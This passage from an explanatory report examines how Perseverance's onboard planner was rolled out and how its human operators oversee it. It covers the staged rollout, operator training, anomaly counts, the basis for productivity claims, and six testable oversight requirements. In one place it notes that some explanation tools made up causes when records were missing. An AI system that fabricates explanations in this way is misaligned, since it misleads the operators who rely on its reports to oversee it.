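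All three trials succeeded, but three trials are too few to reveal much about rare faults. If the chance of failure were the same each time, three successes would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3), at 95% confidence). The trials were mainly meant to check that the results from simulations and the twin also applied on Mars. They did not test ordinary operations, because the engineers had prepared the plans well in advance.

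The operators switched to planning with constraints about six weeks before the rover began to use them, so a mistake in those weeks could show up while the rover was still following a timetable. Other organisations could easily copy this step, since it separates learning to write the new plans from learning to interpret what the robot does with them.

### How the two stages changed the operators' questions

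Waldram compares the first stage to an accordion, because the schedule could stretch or shrink but stayed in order. An operator who knows that order can follow the changes fairly easily, since the usual question is when something ran.

Letting the planner reorder activities makes the day harder to reconstruct. Five activities that can run in any order have 120 possible sequences. Constraints rule out many of these, so an operator who wants to know why one activity came before another has to know which constraints applied. If some activities are also optional, the operator has to ask why the planner chose one plan for the day over another, much as the Atacama scientists did when Zoë's follow-up software was running.

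Waldram says the team came to trust the planner once operators were used to constraints, developers had checked the ground tools, and the mission had begun to save time and energy. Lifting the first-stage restrictions on the planner then became the top long-term priority. Drives could start early and continue until a set time of day or until the battery ran low. Atmospheric scientists began to mark observations as optional.

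Before the rollout, the team told scientists that the planner only adjusted times, and that scientists still controlled when their activities could run and what those activities contained. This described the first stage better than the second. Scientists still set those limits in the second stage, but marking an observation as optional also let the planner decide whether it happened. A team should explain this when it introduces that choice.

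### Training and a temporary interpreter

From February to May 2023, the planner team met the instrument teams every week to work out how their jobs would change. In July, the planner team ran "Flight School", seven live sessions on subjects including writing plans, reading the downlink and dealing with anomalies. The sessions totalled more than 10 hours, and over 150 staff took part. The team recorded them for people who joined later.

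Attendance on this scale is impressive for a mission that was still operating a rover. It shows that people had the chance to learn, but Waldram gives no test results to show how much they learned. A course in July also can't cover every question that will come up with a real schedule in November.

The mission therefore created a temporary role, the onboard planner (OBP) Chair, for a specialist who knew how the planner scheduled activities. The Chair worked with the people preparing plans and those interpreting the data, checked the new files sent to and from the robot, and produced the as-run plan. Other engineers took over these duties after about six months. Waldram says that having an expert in the room helped make up for the gap in training.

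A specialist can answer in minutes a question that might otherwise take days, as some questions did in the Atacama. The risk is that the team works smoothly because one person understands the planner, and nobody notices that the others don't. If the role's six months began with routine use in October 2023, it ended about when the team expected to begin the second stage. The staff had experience by then, but the planner was about to become harder to understand.

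To decide when to end such a role, the specialist can ask the staff to explain each surprising decision by the robot before offering an explanation, and log both answers. If the staff correctly explain 12 of 30 surprises in the first month and 28 of 30 in the fifth, they are probably ready to work alone. If the robot then starts making a new kind of decision, the specialist should return until the staff can explain those decisions equally well.

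### The operating record

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Activities completed | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

The January figures come from Waldram and the later ones from Chien. They show heavy, steady use of the planner but no rise in productivity. The rover completed about 18 activities per sol both up to January 2025 and from then to September.

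From October 2023 to March 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, of which 25 concerned the new system. Waldram counted generously, including problems with anything new in operations. Far more of the 25 described problems caught on the ground, including in simulation, than problems on the rover.

Six of the reports concerned activities that failed. Waldram attributes one and a half of these to the planner's flight software, three and a half to heating and one to a process on the ground, apparently because one failure had two causes. The new method, which gave the rover more to decide, needed different heating files. The scripts that produced these files were imperfect, so people on Earth had the new job of reviewing them by hand and could make mistakes.

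No anomaly forced the mission back to the old method, though it did go back for solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with radio contact, and for a flight software update. If every plan carried the same risk, zero forced returns in 384 plans would put the chance of one below about 0.8% per plan at 95% confidence (using the standard approximation, 3/384).

That bound is less meaningful than it looks, because people decide when to return to the old method. Returning becomes more disruptive as the team loses the old tools and habits, so it may tolerate problems in the second year that would have stopped the rollout in the first week. A record of how serious each anomaly was, judged by the same criteria throughout, would be better evidence than the absence of a return.

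Anomaly reports also include only what somebody noticed. An operator who wrongly believes the planner dropped a photograph to save energy will probably not file a report. If training improves, people may notice more anomalies and the number of reports may rise.

### More than 10% compared with what?

According to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), a paper found that the planner raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. The article's summary doesn't include the baseline or the method behind that figure.

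| Comparison | What a 10% gain would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sols before and after October 2023 | The rover did more per sol than it used to | The terrain, the rover's software and the team changed too |
| Each plan's forecast and what then happened | The rover did more than operators had counted on | The forecasts are deliberately cautious |
| The real day and a simulated timetable for the same day | The rover did more than the old method would have allowed | People have to guess what timetable they would have written |

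The last comparison would be the most informative. The engineers have already converted old timetables into plans for the onboard planner, so they could convert plans back into timetables for a random sample of recent sols, using the temperatures and durations the rover recorded. Someone who did not know how each sol had gone should write the timetables.

Comparing average results from sols before and after the planner's rollout would be simpler but harder to interpret, because it would mix the planner's effect with those of terrain and other upgrades. Perseverance climbed the rim of Jezero Crater between September 2024 and December 2025 (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The steep, fractured ground would tend to slow the rover. Over the same period, engineers improved its ability to drive on slopes and updated its navigation software, which would tend to speed it up.

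In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that optional activities added about 7.7% to the number of activities the operators had required. The scientific return may not have grown by the same proportion. Many of the optional activities were atmospheric observations, and operators might have scheduled some of them as ordinary activities under the old method.

Chien thinks the planner contributes more by finishing the main work sooner. When the rover ends a sol with more charge, the team can avoid setting aside a later sol just to recharge. In a hypothetical sampling campaign, this saves one sol out of ten. The rover carries out the same activities in 10% less time, so it does about 11% more per sol.

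Saving energy helps only if the rover can use what it saves. Waldram reports that when the battery is almost full, the planner keeps the rover's computer running to avoid overcharging, which uses up some of the saved energy. Operators find it hard to plan more work because their cautious forecasts underestimate the battery's charge.

Chien and colleagues report in an October 2026 article that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. They all worked on the planner, as did Waldram, so they know the system best but also have an interest in its success. Their claim that the planner helped is still quite believable, given how much time the old method wasted, but how much it helped is less certain.

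The mission had no parallel control group because there is only one Perseverance. Alternating between methods would have meant maintaining both sets of tools and skills, which the team had worked to avoid. Without such a comparison, the record cannot show that the gradual rollout worked better than a faster one would have.

Even a perfect productivity study would not show whether the team oversaw the robot effectively, because a team that accepted every schedule without understanding it could have completed the same 12,000 activities.

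### Requirements that an organisation can test

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA, aviation and industrial standards, into six categories and 21 subcategories. Later, 412 of another 448 requirements fitted the same scheme. This suggests that the categories cover the field well, but it is not evidence that a team that meets the requirements will oversee its robot well.

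Many of the requirements describe what a system must provide. For example, 23 concern the transparency of decisions, but a robot can provide an explanation that nobody on the shift understands. Others concern people but are too vague to check. One from the US Federal Aviation Administration begins, "Users should be given an adequate understanding of how the automated system works", and an inspector would need to know what counts as adequate.

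The requirements below adapt six of the subcategories and add a test to each. The numbers are examples for a robot under delayed command.

| Requirement | Evidence that the team meets it | How a team could meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operators know which decisions the robot may make | On ten unfamiliar plans, they mark what the robot may move, reorder or drop, and get 90% right | A chart of responsibilities sits in a manual |
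| 2. Operators can establish what the robot did | For 20 past sols, they write a correct account from the normal downlink within 30 minutes each | The data are in an archive, but only the developers can read them |
| 3. Operators can find out why an expected activity did not run before they send the next plan | Replay confirms their explanation in at least 18 of 20 cases | Every missing activity carries the same code, such as "no valid time" |
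| 4. Operators can predict how the robot will respond to common disruptions | They identify at least 80% of the activities that a simulator drops after a slow drive or a cold morning, with few false alarms | Everyone attended the course |
| 5. The tools show when they cannot give a reliable answer | Testers remove or alter records in 20 cases, and the tool reports the gap each time without naming a cause | Every screen carries the same general warning |
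| 6. Operators can reduce the robot's autonomy within one planning cycle | In an unannounced drill every six months, they produce a safe, more restricted plan that runs correctly on the Earth twin | A procedure exists, but nobody has used it since the rollout |

The people who normally work the shift should take these tests, without help from a developer or specialist. Someone outside the development team should choose the cases. Otherwise the team may unintentionally pick decisions that its tools explain well.

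Perseverance's operators can already open an as-run plan, and its engineers can replay a planning run. These tools could support the second and third requirements, but Waldram and Chien do not report in their rollout accounts how often ordinary shift staff reach the right answer with them.

Twenty cases are enough to expose a serious weakness but not to measure performance precisely. If operators explain 18 of 20 missing activities correctly, their true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The team should keep adding real cases after the robot enters service. It should pay most attention to explanations of activities that operators had labelled as required, because losing one of those is usually more serious.

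The fourth requirement needs careful scoring. Nearly all of Perseverance's optional activities run, so a person could score well by predicting that every one will run. The score therefore counts only the activities that the planner drops, and a limit on false alarms stops people from passing by predicting that the planner will drop everything.

Only three of the 361 requirements concern whether a tool reports its own limits. This seems too few, because some of the explanation tools described earlier readily invented a cause when the record lacked one. The fifth requirement is also among the easiest to test, because engineers can delete records from old cases whose answers they know.

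A team should repeat all six tests before each increase in the robot's autonomy, using examples of the new behaviour. Perseverance's operators might have passed easily in the first stage, when the order was fixed, and then struggled with reordering. A team that fails can keep the robot at its current stage, retrain its operators, or allow the new behaviour for only one kind of activity.

The more restricted plan in the last requirement doesn't have to use the old method. Perseverance's team made planned returns to the timetable for conjunction and the software update, so it could still use that method, but staff who join later may never have written a timetable. Going back to a fixed order within the planner would probably be easier, because operators could keep their current tools. A tunnel crew would need to rehearse a much faster change, in which the operator stops one robot from choosing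 its own route and gives it a waypoint while the other robots keep exploring.
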